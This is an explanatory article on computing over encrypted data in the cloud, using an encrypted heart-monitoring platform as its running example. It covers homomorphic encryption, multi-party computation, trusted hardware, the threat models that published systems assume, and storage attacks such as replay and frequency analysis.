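# Encrypted computation in the cloud: threats from malicious operators and manipulated models, and what can be guaranteed

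## What is computation on encrypted data, and who takes part in it?

Computation on encrypted data means analyzing data on a machine whose operator cannot read the data. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is sent over a network or stored on a disk, but a program normally needs the decrypted contents, so a cloud customer has to hand over either readable data or the key. Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and trusted execution environments are three families of techniques that avoid this, and they rest on different assumptions about which parties behave honestly.

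In heart monitoring, for example, a patient wears a sensor that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat. The sensor, or a small gateway in the patient's home, encrypts the readings and sends them to a cloud. A service there stores them, runs a trained model on them to look for irregular beats, and sends back an encrypted result. In *MOZAIK*, Van Kenhove, Pohle and colleagues (2026) describe a research platform they built and tested on this case.

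The case has five roles. The patient is the data owner. The storage operator runs the database that holds the encrypted readings, and the compute operator runs the servers that analyse them. The model provider supplies the trained model. The recipient, who may be the patient or a cardiologist, reads the result.

One company can fill several of these roles. A firm that sells predictions from its own model is both compute operator and model provider. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, count this arrangement among the important uses of the technique. Some designs add a "cryptographic service provider", a second company that manages keys and helps the main cloud with intermediate decryptions, as Sharma and Chen (2020) describe in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*. Distinguishing the roles is useful even when one firm holds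 them all, because a claim such as "the cloud learns nothing" can be true of the storage operator and false of the model provider.

### Four properties a user may want

Secrecy of the input means that only the people the patient has chosen learn the patient's readings. Correctness, which the technical literature usually calls integrity, means that the result comes from the agreed computation on the agreed data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write this as Output = Program(Input). The equation fails if the operator runs a different program, or runs the right program on someone else's heartbeat data. Secrecy of the model protects the provider, who may have spent a lot on training it and may have used other patients' records to do so. Availability means that the answer arrives in time to be useful.

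A system can have any of these properties without the others. On a public blockchain, a shared log that many computers maintain together, every participating machine repeats every computation. This gives strong correctness and good availability but no secrecy, since all the inputs are public. Homomorphic encryption in its standard form hides the readings but gives no assurance that the answer is correct. It also does not automatically hide the model. Van Kenhove and colleagues point out that a user who obtains the result may be able to work out confidential facts about the computation. No form of encryption can guarantee availability, because the operator can switch off the server.

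The properties also depend on each other. Allen and colleagues imagine a patient who sends a medical question over a perfectly secure channel to what looks like a trustworthy model, but the program that receives it forwards every question to an insurance company. The insurer learns the patient's secret even though the channel's encryption works as designed. When a program handles readable data, encrypting the channel does little to keep that data secret without some assurance about which program is running.

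### Semi-honest, malicious and colluding parties

Every guarantee in this field assumes some limit on how badly the parties behave. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A semi-honest compute operator would run the right model on the right readings, but keep a copy of every message that passed through its servers and study the copies later. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. It might run a cheaper model, return yesterday's result, alter the encrypted data, or stop halfway.

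Parties can collude by pooling what they know, even while each follows the protocol exactly. Cryptographers therefore state how many of the computing parties an attacker may control at once. An "honest majority" protocol stays secure if the attacker controls fewer than half of them, and a "dishonest majority" protocol stays secure even if the attacker controls half or more, as long as at least one party remains honest.

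Most of the systems for training models on encrypted data that Sharma and Chen surveyed assume a semi-honest cloud. Systems with two servers often also assume that the servers do not collude, and most of the literature treats whoever uses the finished model as trusted. Viand and colleagues accept the semi-honest assumption where institutions already trust one another, or where encryption serves mainly to satisfy a regulation. Otherwise, they object that an intruder can take over even a reputable company's server. That objection seems decisive for medical data in a public cloud, because the assumption concerns the server's behavior, which a reputable company may not always control.

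### Sealing the data for storage

The readings must be stored securely in a database before anyone computes on them. The standard tool is authenticated encryption, which hides a message and makes any change to it detectable. Encryption takes four inputs: a secret key, the message, a nonce (a number that the sender uses only once), and "associated data", which need not be secret but which the encryption binds to the message. Decryption returns the message only if the key, nonce, associated data and ciphertext all match. Otherwise it returns only a failure symbol.

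Suppose the sensor encrypts a pulse of 72 with the nonce 1041 and the patient's identity number as associated data. If the storage operator flips a single bit of the ciphertext, decryption fails. If the operator files the record under another patient, decryption with that patient's number also fails. Very small devices can run this kind of encryption. In August 2025 the US standards agency NIST (2025) published a standard, based on the Ascon family of algorithms, for devices with limited resources, such as low-power sensors and medical implants.

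Authenticated encryption doesn't let an operator compute on the encrypted data, though. To add two encrypted readings, the operator would have to produce a new valid ciphertext without the key, which authenticated encryption is designed to prevent.

### Homomorphic encryption with small numbers

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets anyone compute on ciphertexts without the secret key. Older schemes managed one operation each: RSA ciphertexts can be multiplied together, and ciphertexts of the Paillier scheme can be added. In 2009 Craig Gentry proposed the first fully homomorphic scheme (FHE), which allows any computation. Modern schemes rest on a problem called learning with errors, and Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, gives the basic formula:

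b = a·s + Δ·m + e (mod q)

Here m is the message, s is the secret key, and e is a small random error. The sender picks a new random number a for each message. The scaling factor Δ makes the message large enough to distinguish from the error. "Mod q" means that only the remainder after division by q is kept. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b).

With q = 1000, Δ = 100 and the key s = 7, a message is a single digit from 0 to 9. To encrypt a 3, the patient's device scales it to 300, picks a = 123 and draws the error 2. It computes 123·7 + 300 + 2 = 1163, which is 163 modulo 1000, so b = 163. The ciphertext is (123, 163). To decrypt, the patient computes b − a·s = 163 − 861 = −698, which is 302 modulo 1000. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 300, so the message was 3.

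The error looks like a nuisance, but the security depends on it. Without it b would be 161, and anybody who happened to know that the message was 3 could subtract 300 and solve 123·s = 861 (mod 1000) for the key. A real key is a long list of numbers, and a list of k numbers falls to k such equations by school algebra. With errors in the equations the algebra no longer works directly. Ko's intuition is that if each error can take r values, an attacker who tries them all faces r^k combinations. (The toy key protects nothing, of course, since there are only a thousand candidates to try. Only the arithmetic carries over.)

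Suppose a second ciphertext, (456, 391), encrypts a 2 with the error −1. The server adds the two pairs component by component and gets (579, 554). To decrypt the result, the patient computes 554 − 579·7, which is 501 modulo 1000 and rounds to 5. The server has added 3 and 2 without seeing either. It can also multiply a ciphertext by a known number, component by component. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) notes that multiplying two ciphertexts together requires additional techniques.

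Errors add up along with the messages, and decryption works only while the total error stays below Δ/2, here 50. If the server adds 26 copies of (123, 163), the true sum is 78, whose last digit is 8, but the errors add up to 52. Decryption then yields 852, which rounds to 9 instead of 8, even though everyone followed the protocol. FHE schemes deal with this by "bootstrapping", an operation on the ciphertext that reduces the error so the computation can continue. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, and Viand and colleagues report that current applications usually avoid it by fixing in advance how deep the computation may go.

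For heart readings, Van Kenhove and colleagues use CKKS, a scheme that encrypts whole lists of real numbers at once and adds or multiplies them entry by entry. Because CKKS does not round the error away, decryption returns a slightly inexact result, much as ordinary computer arithmetic does with decimals. CKKS handles only additions and multiplications well, so designers replace the other functions in a neural network with polynomials that approximate them.

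### Malleability

The same property that lets the server add two messages also lets it change one. Adding 100 to the second number of the earlier ciphertext (123, 163) gives (123, 263), which decrypts to 263 − 861, or 402 modulo 1000, and rounds to 4. The server has turned a 3 into a 4 without having the key or knowing that the message was a 3. Doubling both numbers of the original pair turns the 3 into a 6. If the digit counts irregular beats, the operator can raise the count at will.

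This property is called malleability, which means that someone can change a ciphertext so that its content changes predictably. The patient can't detect the change from the altered pair, because they see 402, with the same small error of 2 as before, and a genuine encryption of 4 could have produced the same result.

A message authentication code, the short unforgeable tag that many authenticated encryption schemes use to detect changes, would not solve this problem because it would flag the server's legitimate additions as well as its illegitimate ones. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) finds that typical integrity mechanisms, including digital signatures, conflict with the malleability that FHE requires. Special tags that survive some computation do exist, but they have their own limits. A wrong answer is not the most serious risk, since a malicious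 server can also use malleability to attack the secret key itself, as Viand and colleagues warn.

### What IND-CPA promises

Cryptographers still call these schemes secure, in a precise sense. The basic notion is IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), which is defined as a game that *PixCrypt* (2026) sets out step by step.

An attacker may ask for encryptions of as many messages as it has time for. It then names two messages of equal length. A referee secretly tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two with fresh randomness, and hands over the ciphertext. The attacker has to guess which message is inside. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its success rate and one half:

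advantage = | Pr[correct guess] − 1/2 |

A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks extremely fast as the keys grow longer.

Under this definition, even an attacker who knows that the patient's reading is one of two values cannot tell which. The toy scheme needs fresh random numbers to meet this definition. If the device always used a = 123 and e = 2, every 3 would encrypt to (123, 163), and the attacker could win the game by asking for an encryption of 3 and comparing it with the ciphertext to be identified. The two messages in the game must have equal length because encryption may not hide how long a message is.

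However, the attacker in this game never submits an altered ciphertext and never sees a decryption. IND-CPA therefore does not cover correctness, and a server that turns a 3 into a 4 breaks none of its rules and gains no advantage in the game. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library, state that all of the library's schemes are IND-CPA secure and that users should therefore expect to run them in the semi-honest model, where nobody tampers with ciphertexts.

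### Splitting the data among several servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) uses several servers instead of a single powerful one. The data owner splits the data into shares, and the servers compute on them together. Any group of servers below a certain size learns nothing about the data.

To share the number 7 modulo 16, the patient's device picks two shares at random, say 5 and 9, and chooses the third so that all three add up to 7 modulo 16. The third share is then also 9, because 5 + 9 + 9 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 16. Each server gets one share. If the first two servers pool their shares, they know that these add up to 14, but the missing share could be anything from 0 to 15, so the secret could be too, with all sixteen values equally likely. Two shares contain no information about the secret, so the protection does not depend on any mathematical problem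 being hard to solve.

The servers can add two shared numbers without communicating. If the device shares a 4 as 2, 6 and 12, each server adds its share of the 4 to its share of the 7, and the servers end up with 7, 15 and 5. These sum to 27, and the remainder after dividing by 16 is 11, which is 7 plus 4.

Multiplication takes more work. The usual method, a trick of Donald Beaver's, starts from a stock of shared random numbers u, v and w with w = u·v, which the servers prepare before the data arrives. To multiply x by y, they jointly reveal d = x − u and f = y − v. Since u and v are random and secret, d and f give away nothing about x and y. The servers then obtain shares of the product from the identity

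x·y = d·v + f·u + w + d·f

With x = 7, y = 4, u = 3, v = 10 and w = 14 (that is, 30 modulo 16), the revealed numbers are d = 4 and f = 10. The right-hand side is 40 + 30 + 14 + 40 = 124, which equals 12 modulo 16, as does 7·4 = 28. Each multiplication requires a round of messages between the servers, and a neural network contains a great many multiplications.

Van Kenhove and colleagues use a variant in which each of three servers holds two of the three shares. Any two servers can then reconstruct the secret, but one server's shares reveal nothing about it. Two dishonest servers can therefore read everything by colluding, whereas in the plain version all three would have to collude.

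The model provider can split the model's parameters in the same way, so that no single server has access to the model either. Alternatively, the patient's device and the model provider can run a protocol between themselves, but this puts a heavy load on the device, so many recent designs use outside servers instead.

Shares are as malleable as homomorphic ciphertexts. In plain secret sharing, if a server holding a 9 reports a 10, the reconstructed value changes from 7 to 8. Protocols for semi-honest servers leave out the checks needed to catch this, so protocols against malicious servers have to add them.

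### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead runs the program on readable data, inside a part of the machine that is meant to be closed to the machine's operator. Normally, the operating system and the hypervisor beneath it, which divides one physical machine among many customers, can read the memory of every program above them. A TEE isolates a program from both. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the hypervisor and operating system never possess (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), and it guards that memory against tampering. Attestation lets a remote patient check which software was loaded. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The patient's device checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects,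 and sends the readings only if both checks pass. Recent graphics processors, which run large AI models, offer the same protection.

Designers of TEEs assume a strong attacker. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes an adversary with access to the complete system software, from the bootloader to the hypervisor. Attestation also offers some of the correctness that plain HE lacks, since it ties a result to a known program, but that program may still be faulty.

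Protected hardware slows computation far less than MPC does. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown from NVIDIA's protected mode below 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters, and near zero for one with 70 billion. They cite a leading MPC system that takes roughly five minutes to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. The gap matters less for a heartbeat classifier, which is far smaller than these models, but it explains why commercial services for large models have mostly chosen protected hardware.

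To get that speed, the customer must trust other people. With MPC, the patient must trust the servers' operators not to collude, whereas HE's security depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve and, in its plain form, on the server following the protocol. With a TEE, the customer must trust the chip's manufacturer, whose signature backs every attestation, and the cloud company that guards the building, because server TEEs are not built to withstand physical attack.

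## What does a published system promise, and what does it exclude?

MOZAIK, the heart-monitoring platform that Van Kenhove and colleagues built, is a useful test case because its designers implemented the same service twice, once with MPC and once with FHE, and stated their assumptions about each party. Each reading is one heartbeat, recorded as 187 numbers covering about 1.5 seconds. The sensor sends a reading every ten seconds, and the patient should have a result within ten seconds.

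The model is a small neural network with about 17,000 parameters, which sorts beats into five classes, including normal and ventricular beats. Without encryption it is right 96% of the time. (Normal beats make up 82.8% of the dataset, so a program that always answered "normal" would already score almost 83%.)

### One reading through three servers

In the MPC version, the sensor encrypts the reading's 187 numbers with AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, instead of splitting them into shares. The 16-byte key stays with the user, and the associated data are the user's identity and the nonce. The encrypted reading is 1,524 bytes long, 28 more than the reading itself. The storage platform then holds the ciphertext.

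Analysis starts when the user requests it on a web page. Three servers must work on a reading that none of them may see, so the user's browser gives each server one share of the key. It creates the shares with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. If the key were 1011, the browser might pick 0110 and 1100 at random as the first two shares. These combine to 1010, so the third share has to be 0001 for all three to combine to the key. The browser encrypts each share with the public key of its intended server and uploads all three to the storage platform, whose operator cannot decrypt them.

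Each server fetches the encrypted reading and its own key share. The servers then run AES decryption together using MPC, which leaves each of them with only shares of the reading. The model provider has already split the neural network's parameters among them, so they can run the network on these shares to obtain shares of five scores, one for each class. They encrypt the scores with AES, again using MPC, to produce an ordinary 56-byte ciphertext under the user's key. All three servers send this ciphertext to the storage platform, which keeps the version that at least two of them agree on. The user's browser decrypts it.

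### Tying the key to one request

The storage operator passes the user's request on to the servers, so it could alter the request. It could ask for a month of readings when the user released ten minutes, or for a different analysis. The result would still be encrypted under the user's key, so the operator could not read it.

A lie about which servers are taking part would be more dangerous. Suppose the operator gave an honest server two partners that the operator secretly controlled. The honest server would begin the protocol by sharing its piece of the key with them, and in this type of MPC any two servers can reconstruct what the third has shared. By repeating this with each honest server, the operator would collect all three pieces and could decrypt everything the user had stored.

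Van Kenhove and colleagues prevent this with associated data. When the browser encrypts a key share, it binds the share to a list containing:

- the user's identity
- the public keys of all three servers, and that of the server receiving this share
- the identifiers of the chosen readings, or a start and end time if the user has agreed to continuous analysis
- the type of analysis
- the encryption algorithm that the sensor used

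A server rebuilds this list from the operator's request and uses it to try to decrypt its key share. If the operator has changed any item, the two lists differ and decryption fails. For continuous analysis, the server also checks the clock, so the operator cannot reuse key shares after the user's permission has expired. The designers describe the encrypted key shares as a technical part of the user's consent.

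Anyone can encrypt a message to a server's public key, so the operator could make up key shares. But it does not know the user's key, so its shares would combine into the wrong key, and the reading would fail its authentication check. The result carries similar associated data, so the operator cannot present the answer to one request as the answer to another.

All of this depends on honest servers making the checks. Two colluding servers could reconstruct the key during an approved analysis and use it to decrypt readings the user never released for analysis.

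### The same reading with FHE

In the FHE version, the sensor encrypts the reading directly with CKKS. One ciphertext is 57 MiB, about 39,000 times the size of the AES version. A sensor that sent every reading in its own ciphertext would need a steady upload speed of about 48 megabits per second. One ciphertext can hold many readings, so a device could save bandwidth by collecting them before sending, but the patient would wait longer.

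A single server fetches the ciphertext and the user's evaluation keys. The evaluation keys are public, and the server needs them to multiply ciphertexts and to move entries around inside an encrypted list. They take up 26 GiB for each user, in addition to a 29 MiB secret key and a 71 MiB public key. For each layer of the network in turn, the server multiplies the encrypted list by the layer's weights, adds constants, and evaluates a polynomial that approximates the layer's activation function (the non-linear step). This produces another 57 MiB ciphertext, which the user's browser decrypts.

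This is much simpler to run because it needs no key shares or messages between servers, but it has no counterpart to the binding step. An FHE server never needs the user's secret key, so withholding the key until the conditions are right would not stop the server from computing. If the storage operator substitutes another of the user's readings or requests a different analysis, the computation still runs. Only the user can read the answer, but they can't tell from it which computation produced it. The platform checks permissions before forwarding a request, but the storage operator runs that check.

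### Who may misbehave in MOZAIK

Van Kenhove and colleagues consider a single attacker who wants to harm another user. The attacker may control both any number of users and the whole storage platform, and all of these may act maliciously.

In the MPC version, the attacker may also control one of the three servers, again maliciously, so the design has to withstand a storage operator that works together with one server. If that server cheats, the honest ones detect this and stop, so the patient gets no result instead of a false one. Cryptographers call this "security with abort".

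The threat model assumes that the FHE server is at worst semi-honest, and it assumes the same of the model provider in both versions. The provider can study whatever it sees, but it has to supply the agreed model. The threat model explicitly excludes a provider that changes the model's parameters or architecture to learn about users' inputs, although such attacks exist.

Attacks that extract the model's parameters or training data, including model inversion and membership inference, are out of scope too. The stated reason is that the attacker's target is the user, not the model or its provider. More fundamentally, encrypting the computation does not stop these attacks, because they start from the correct outputs that the system is supposed to deliver. The exclusion matters little to a patient who only has a heartbeat classified, but it matters more to the patients whose records trained the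 model, who have no guarantees under this threat model.

These assumptions fall short of one of the project's own design goals, "resilience against threats", which covers malicious cloud providers and attacks on encrypted computation. The MPC version largely meets this goal as long as no two servers collude, but the FHE version does not. The designers acknowledge that a malicious party can alter FHE ciphertexts, deliberately make computations fail and gradually learn about the encrypted data. They mention zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy but warn that these may add significant overhead.

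The FHE threat model also seems to have a gap. It allows for a malicious storage operator, who holds the ciphertexts before the server fetches them. Van Kenhove and colleagues describe no signature or tag on the CKKS ciphertexts that would reveal a change. Without one, the storage operator could make the same alterations that the threat model rules out for the server.

### What the protection costs

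Van Kenhove and colleagues timed the classification step for different numbers of readings. All times are in seconds.

| Readings | No encryption | MPC, semi-honest | MPC, malicious | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.082 | 0.153 | 40 |
| 16 | 0.0009 | 0.145 | 0.583 | 179 |
| 256 | 0.0015 | 1.19 | 8.37 | 179 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 41 | 321 | no figure |

For one reading, MPC that protects against a malicious server takes about 250 times as long as unencrypted computation, and FHE takes about 67,000 times as long. These ratios are rough because the unencrypted version ran on a laptop with a graphics processor, while the encrypted versions ran on ordinary server processors.

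Protection against a malicious server less than doubles the running time for one reading, but makes it almost eight times as long for 10,000. Most of the extra time goes into preparation, when the servers produce the shared random numbers they later use for multiplication. For 10,000 readings, preparation takes 250 seconds in the malicious setting and 7 in the semi-honest one. The servers can in principle do this work while they are idle, because it does not depend on the readings. The remaining work takes 71 seconds instead of 34.

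The FHE server spends about 20 seconds of every run loading keys from disk, which is half the time for a single reading. Batching 256 readings reduces the time per reading to 0.7 seconds, but all the readings have to come from the same user because they share a key.

One reading takes 1.06 seconds with MPC and 41 seconds with FHE, from the user's request to the stored result. MPC stays within the ten-second limit for up to 240 readings at a time and can serve 138 patients in continuous operation. FHE exceeds the limit even for one reading. Its polynomial approximations also reduce accuracy from 96% to 95%, while MPC matches the unencrypted model.

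The MPC figures come from servers joined by a 10-gigabit link. MPC servers exchange messages throughout the computation, so a slower network would make it take longer. Patients have more reason to believe that three servers will not collude if independent organizations run them, but such organizations are less likely to have their machines side by side on a fast network.

FHE can also run faster than these figures suggest. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran FHE on several graphics processors and took 8.8 seconds for BERT-Base, a language model thousands of times larger than the heartbeat classifier. With Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, it took 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce the first word of the answer. Faster hardware may therefore bring encrypted heartbeat analysis under ten seconds, but the system would still rely on the same assumptions about the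 server.

### Where other systems draw the line

Jayashankar and colleagues assume that both the user and the model provider are honest-but-curious. They exclude a malicious server that returns wrong results, and anything the provider can infer from the size or structure of the computation, such as input length. They also exclude model stealing, because the client receives the model's outputs.

*FHEON*, a framework for encrypted image classification (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025), makes the same semi-honest assumption. It excludes active attacks, denial of service and side channels (leaks through physical effects such as timing). Its threat model does not mention model inversion or membership inference, so readers have to work out what might remain possible from the semi-honest assumption and the plaintext weights on the server.

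*HE-MAN* (Nocker, Drexel and colleagues, 2023), a toolset for running existing neural networks on encrypted data, promises to protect the model as well as the input. Nocker, Drexel and colleagues argue that users cannot learn the model's weights because they never receive the model. But they put model inversion and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) out of scope. The promise therefore covers direct access to the model file but does not stop a user from copying the model with enough queries.

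*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the clearest statement of limits, in a section headed "What is not claimed". The provider performs the additions and multiplications on data encrypted with CKKS. The data owner's computer decrypts intermediate values, applies the functions that CKKS handles badly, and encrypts the results again. Processing one DNA sequence took 6,683 seconds on a single graphics processor.

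Galanopoulos and colleagues do not claim to keep the model secret, because the client sees enough intermediate values that a determined one could reconstruct the weights layer by layer. They also assume that the provider never alters a ciphertext to probe the client. This is a demanding assumption because the client decrypts values from the provider many times in every run and sends back responses that depend on them.

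*HE-DAP* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computes encrypted statistics instead of running a trained model, so attacks on a model do not arise. Its threat model, too, excludes a malicious server.

| System | Malicious server | Attacks on the model through its outputs | Other exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOZAIK (Van Kenhove and colleagues) | covered for storage and one of three MPC servers, excluded for the FHE server | excluded | manipulated models |
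| Cerium (Jayashankar and colleagues) | excluded | model stealing excluded | input size and other metadata |
| FHEON (Njungle and colleagues) | excluded | not mentioned | side channels, denial of service |
| HE-MAN (Nocker and colleagues) | excluded | inversion and extraction excluded | none stated |
| Genomic model (Galanopoulos and colleagues) | excluded | no secrecy claimed for the model | traffic analysis, side channels, compromised clients |
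| HE-DAP (Park and colleagues) | excluded | no trained model | none stated |

In practice, "not mentioned" and "none stated" give the user no more protection against an attack than an explicit exclusion would, and less information.

These systems are typical of the field. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examines 62 systems that run Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on protected data. Most assume a semi-honest attacker. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems has published results that can be compared directly, because the task, the threat model, the accuracy and the way of measuring overhead must all match. Even that pair exists only because one team reimplemented another's system. A faster system may therefore offer weaker guarantees,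 for instance by relying on an extra server that the user has to trust not to collude.

The survey *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) calls the malicious model more realistic than the semi-honest one, but protocols for the semi-honest model are usually more efficient. This is the main reason the semi-honest assumption is popular.

### Would a cheating provider be caught?

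Some designers also argue that the assumption is realistic. Park and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a server would not do anything to "compromise its own trustworthiness and business". In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for Talaria, a system that splits a language model's work between protected hardware and the cloud's ordinary graphics processors. They write that a provider depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if anyone detected tampering.

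Concern for reputation deters tampering only if somebody would detect it. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Such a party behaves well when the risk of detection is high, but has no reputational reason to be honest when that risk is close to zero.

The FHE version of MOZAIK misclassifies 5 heartbeats in 100 even when the provider is honest. If the provider saved money by running a cheaper model that misclassifies 6 in 100, the patient would need about 3,100 beats already classified by a cardiologist to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider. If the provider altered only a few of one patient's results, the average error rate would hardly change. The individual results would not reveal the change either, since a modified ciphertext can decrypt as smoothly as a correct one.

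Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) tested the reputation argument in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*. They studied MPC protocols that protect only against semi-honest servers, and used a weakness that nearly all of these share. When the servers multiply two secret numbers, a cheating server can add an amount of its choice to the product without knowing either number. If the protocol next compares the product with a threshold, a large enough addition decides the outcome whatever the numbers were.

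Attackers who interfered in this way at selected points could corrupt the finished model or make it leak exact training examples, with essentially no risk of detection. Measuring the model's accuracy on test data, a common check, does not reliably catch such attacks. The experiments refute the general claim that a cheating server will reveal itself through obvious malfunctions. They do not show that someone could cheat MOZAIK's patients in the same way, because they concern the training of models, not their later use, and Jagielski and colleagues simulated the attacks on unencrypted data instead of running full MPC.

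Concern for the company's reputation also does not restrain the intruder that Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi worry about, or an employee who expects to remain anonymous.

There are better arguments for accepting a semi-honest cloud. Encryption that holds only against semi-honest parties still protects against a stolen backup or an administrator who looks through stored files, and for many users these may be the more likely dangers. Customers can also make cheating easier to detect by sending test readings with known answers. Encrypted test readings look like any others, so a server cannot process only the tests correctly. Such tests would make the reputation argument much stronger, but only for providers whose customers run them, and they would do little against an attack on a single patient.

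Huang and colleagues add that attestation already limits what a provider can do. But in their system, attestation covers only the protected machine, while ordinary graphics processors outside it do the multiplications with the model's weights. A provider could return wrong results from those processors and still pass the attestation check. Huang and colleagues leave protection against a fully malicious cloud to future work.

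How much computing time the semi-honest assumption saves depends on the system. In MOZAIK's MPC version, protection against one malicious server adds 0.07 seconds to the classification of a heartbeat, and the result still arrives well within the ten-second limit. Leaving out the protection is hard to justify in that case, whatever the provider's reputation. With FHE, the protection requires additional proofs that take a lot of computation, which explains the semi-honest assumption better than any confidence that cheating would be caught.

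## What can the operator of the storage still see and change?

The storage operator holds every encrypted record and answers every request for one. Authenticated encryption hides the contents and reveals any alteration, but it checks each record separately. It therefore cannot detect whether the operator has returned an old version, left records out, or given the patient and the cardiologist different records. The operator also sees how large the records are, which ones people fetch, when, and how often.

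### Yesterday's reading in place of today's

Suppose the sensor takes 8,640 readings a day, numbers them, and uses each number as the nonce. Reading 1041, taken at nine o'clock yesterday, shows a pulse of 72, and reading 9681, taken at nine o'clock today, shows a pulse of 140. When the cardiologist's program asks for the latest reading, the operator sends 1041 instead of 9681.

Decryption succeeds because the sensor produced this record and nobody has altered it. The cardiologist sees a pulse of 72 and no error message.

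Cryptographers call this a replay attack, or a rollback when the operator returns a whole database to an earlier state. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authenticity (the data come from a trusted party) from freshness (the data are the latest version). Authenticated encryption provides authenticity but not freshness.

The operator could also withhold reading 9681 and blame a lost connection. MOZAIK's key binding fixes which readings a request covers, but it cannot show that a reading was missing when the user chose them.

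### Counters, hash trees and state kept by the client

The simplest defence is a counter. If the cardiologist's program has stored the number of the last reading it received, 9680, it can reject reading 1041 as too old. It can also detect a gap if reading 9681 comes straight after 9679. A counter does not reveal that the operator is holding back the newest readings, because a flat sensor battery would look the same. It also works poorly for records that change, such as a list of medicines, since the program would have to store the current version number of every record.

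A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, protects a collection of records with one short value. A hash is a fingerprint of data, usually 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The client hashes each record, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single "root" remains. To prove that a record belongs to the collection, the operator sends it with the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and the client recomputes the root and checks that it matches. A year of heart readings comes to about 3.2 million records, so each proof needs 22 fingerprints, or 704 bytes. If the operator changes, removes or replaces a record, the proof for that record no longer leads to the root.

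However, an old root still matches the old data, so the client must keep the current root where the operator cannot reset it, either on its own device or in protected memory tied to a counter that can only increase.

*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete version of this defence. Opal stores the long-term memory of a personal AI assistant on an untrusted disk, and a program inside protected hardware reads and writes it. The user's device keeps a secret key and a counter. After each request, the program stores the counter and the current roots, together with an authentication code that only someone with the user's key could compute. It accepts the next request only if the device's counter is exactly one higher than the stored one. Kaviani and colleagues explain that the provider must not hold the device's counter, even encrypted, because it could return an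 old counter with the matching old record. A user's devices therefore have to share the counter over a channel the provider does not control.

The same need arises when several people use the data. An operator could show the patient's phone a history that includes this morning's alarming reading and show the cardiologist one that omits it. Each version has a valid tree and a counter that only rises, so neither person notices. They can discover the difference only by comparing roots directly, for example in a call.

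These defences detect deletion but cannot restore a deleted record, so the patient still needs a second copy. They also slow busy disks. Burke and colleagues found that a modern hash tree cut throughput by 67% compared with encryption alone when almost all operations were writes. Some systems regain the speed by checking data later in large batches, but with batches of 100,000 blocks an application works with unchecked data for 0.8 seconds on average. Burke and colleagues' design checks every read immediately and updates the tree in the background, reaching more than 85% of the speed of encryption alone. The slowdown hardly matters for a sensor that writes once every ten seconds.

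Strict rollback protection also hinders honest administrators, who sometimes need to restore a backup. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that permits rollbacks under an agreed policy and records each one in a log that nobody can secretly edit.

Commercial products often lack such protection. In *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) examined the password managers Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane, which together have more than 60 million users, and assumed a fully malicious server. They found 25 attacks, most of which can recover passwords. Several work because the products protect at most single fields, not the user's whole collection. The server can swap encrypted fields between entries and, in Dashlane, replay old changes. Some of these attacks work even when the product uses authenticated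 encryption properly. The vendors have been working on fixes since the researchers told them about the attacks.

### Reading a column from its frequencies

An operator who changes nothing can still learn a lot by counting. Some encrypted databases use weaker encryption so that the server can search quickly. Deterministic encryption turns equal values into equal ciphertexts, so the server can find all patients with a given diagnosis. Order-preserving encryption keeps ciphertexts in the same order as the values, so the server can find everyone over 65.

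Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tested what this reveals. They encrypted single columns of patient records from 200 large US hospitals in these two ways, then tried to recover the values using public data about similar patients. They used no keys and observed no searches.

Against deterministic encryption, the attack matched the most common ciphertext with the most common value in the public data, the second most common with the second, and so on. A column that records whether a patient died contains only two different ciphertexts. Most hospital patients survive, so the more common ciphertext almost certainly means "survived". The attack recovered this column for every patient in at least 99% of the hospitals, and the severity of every patient's illness in at least 51%.

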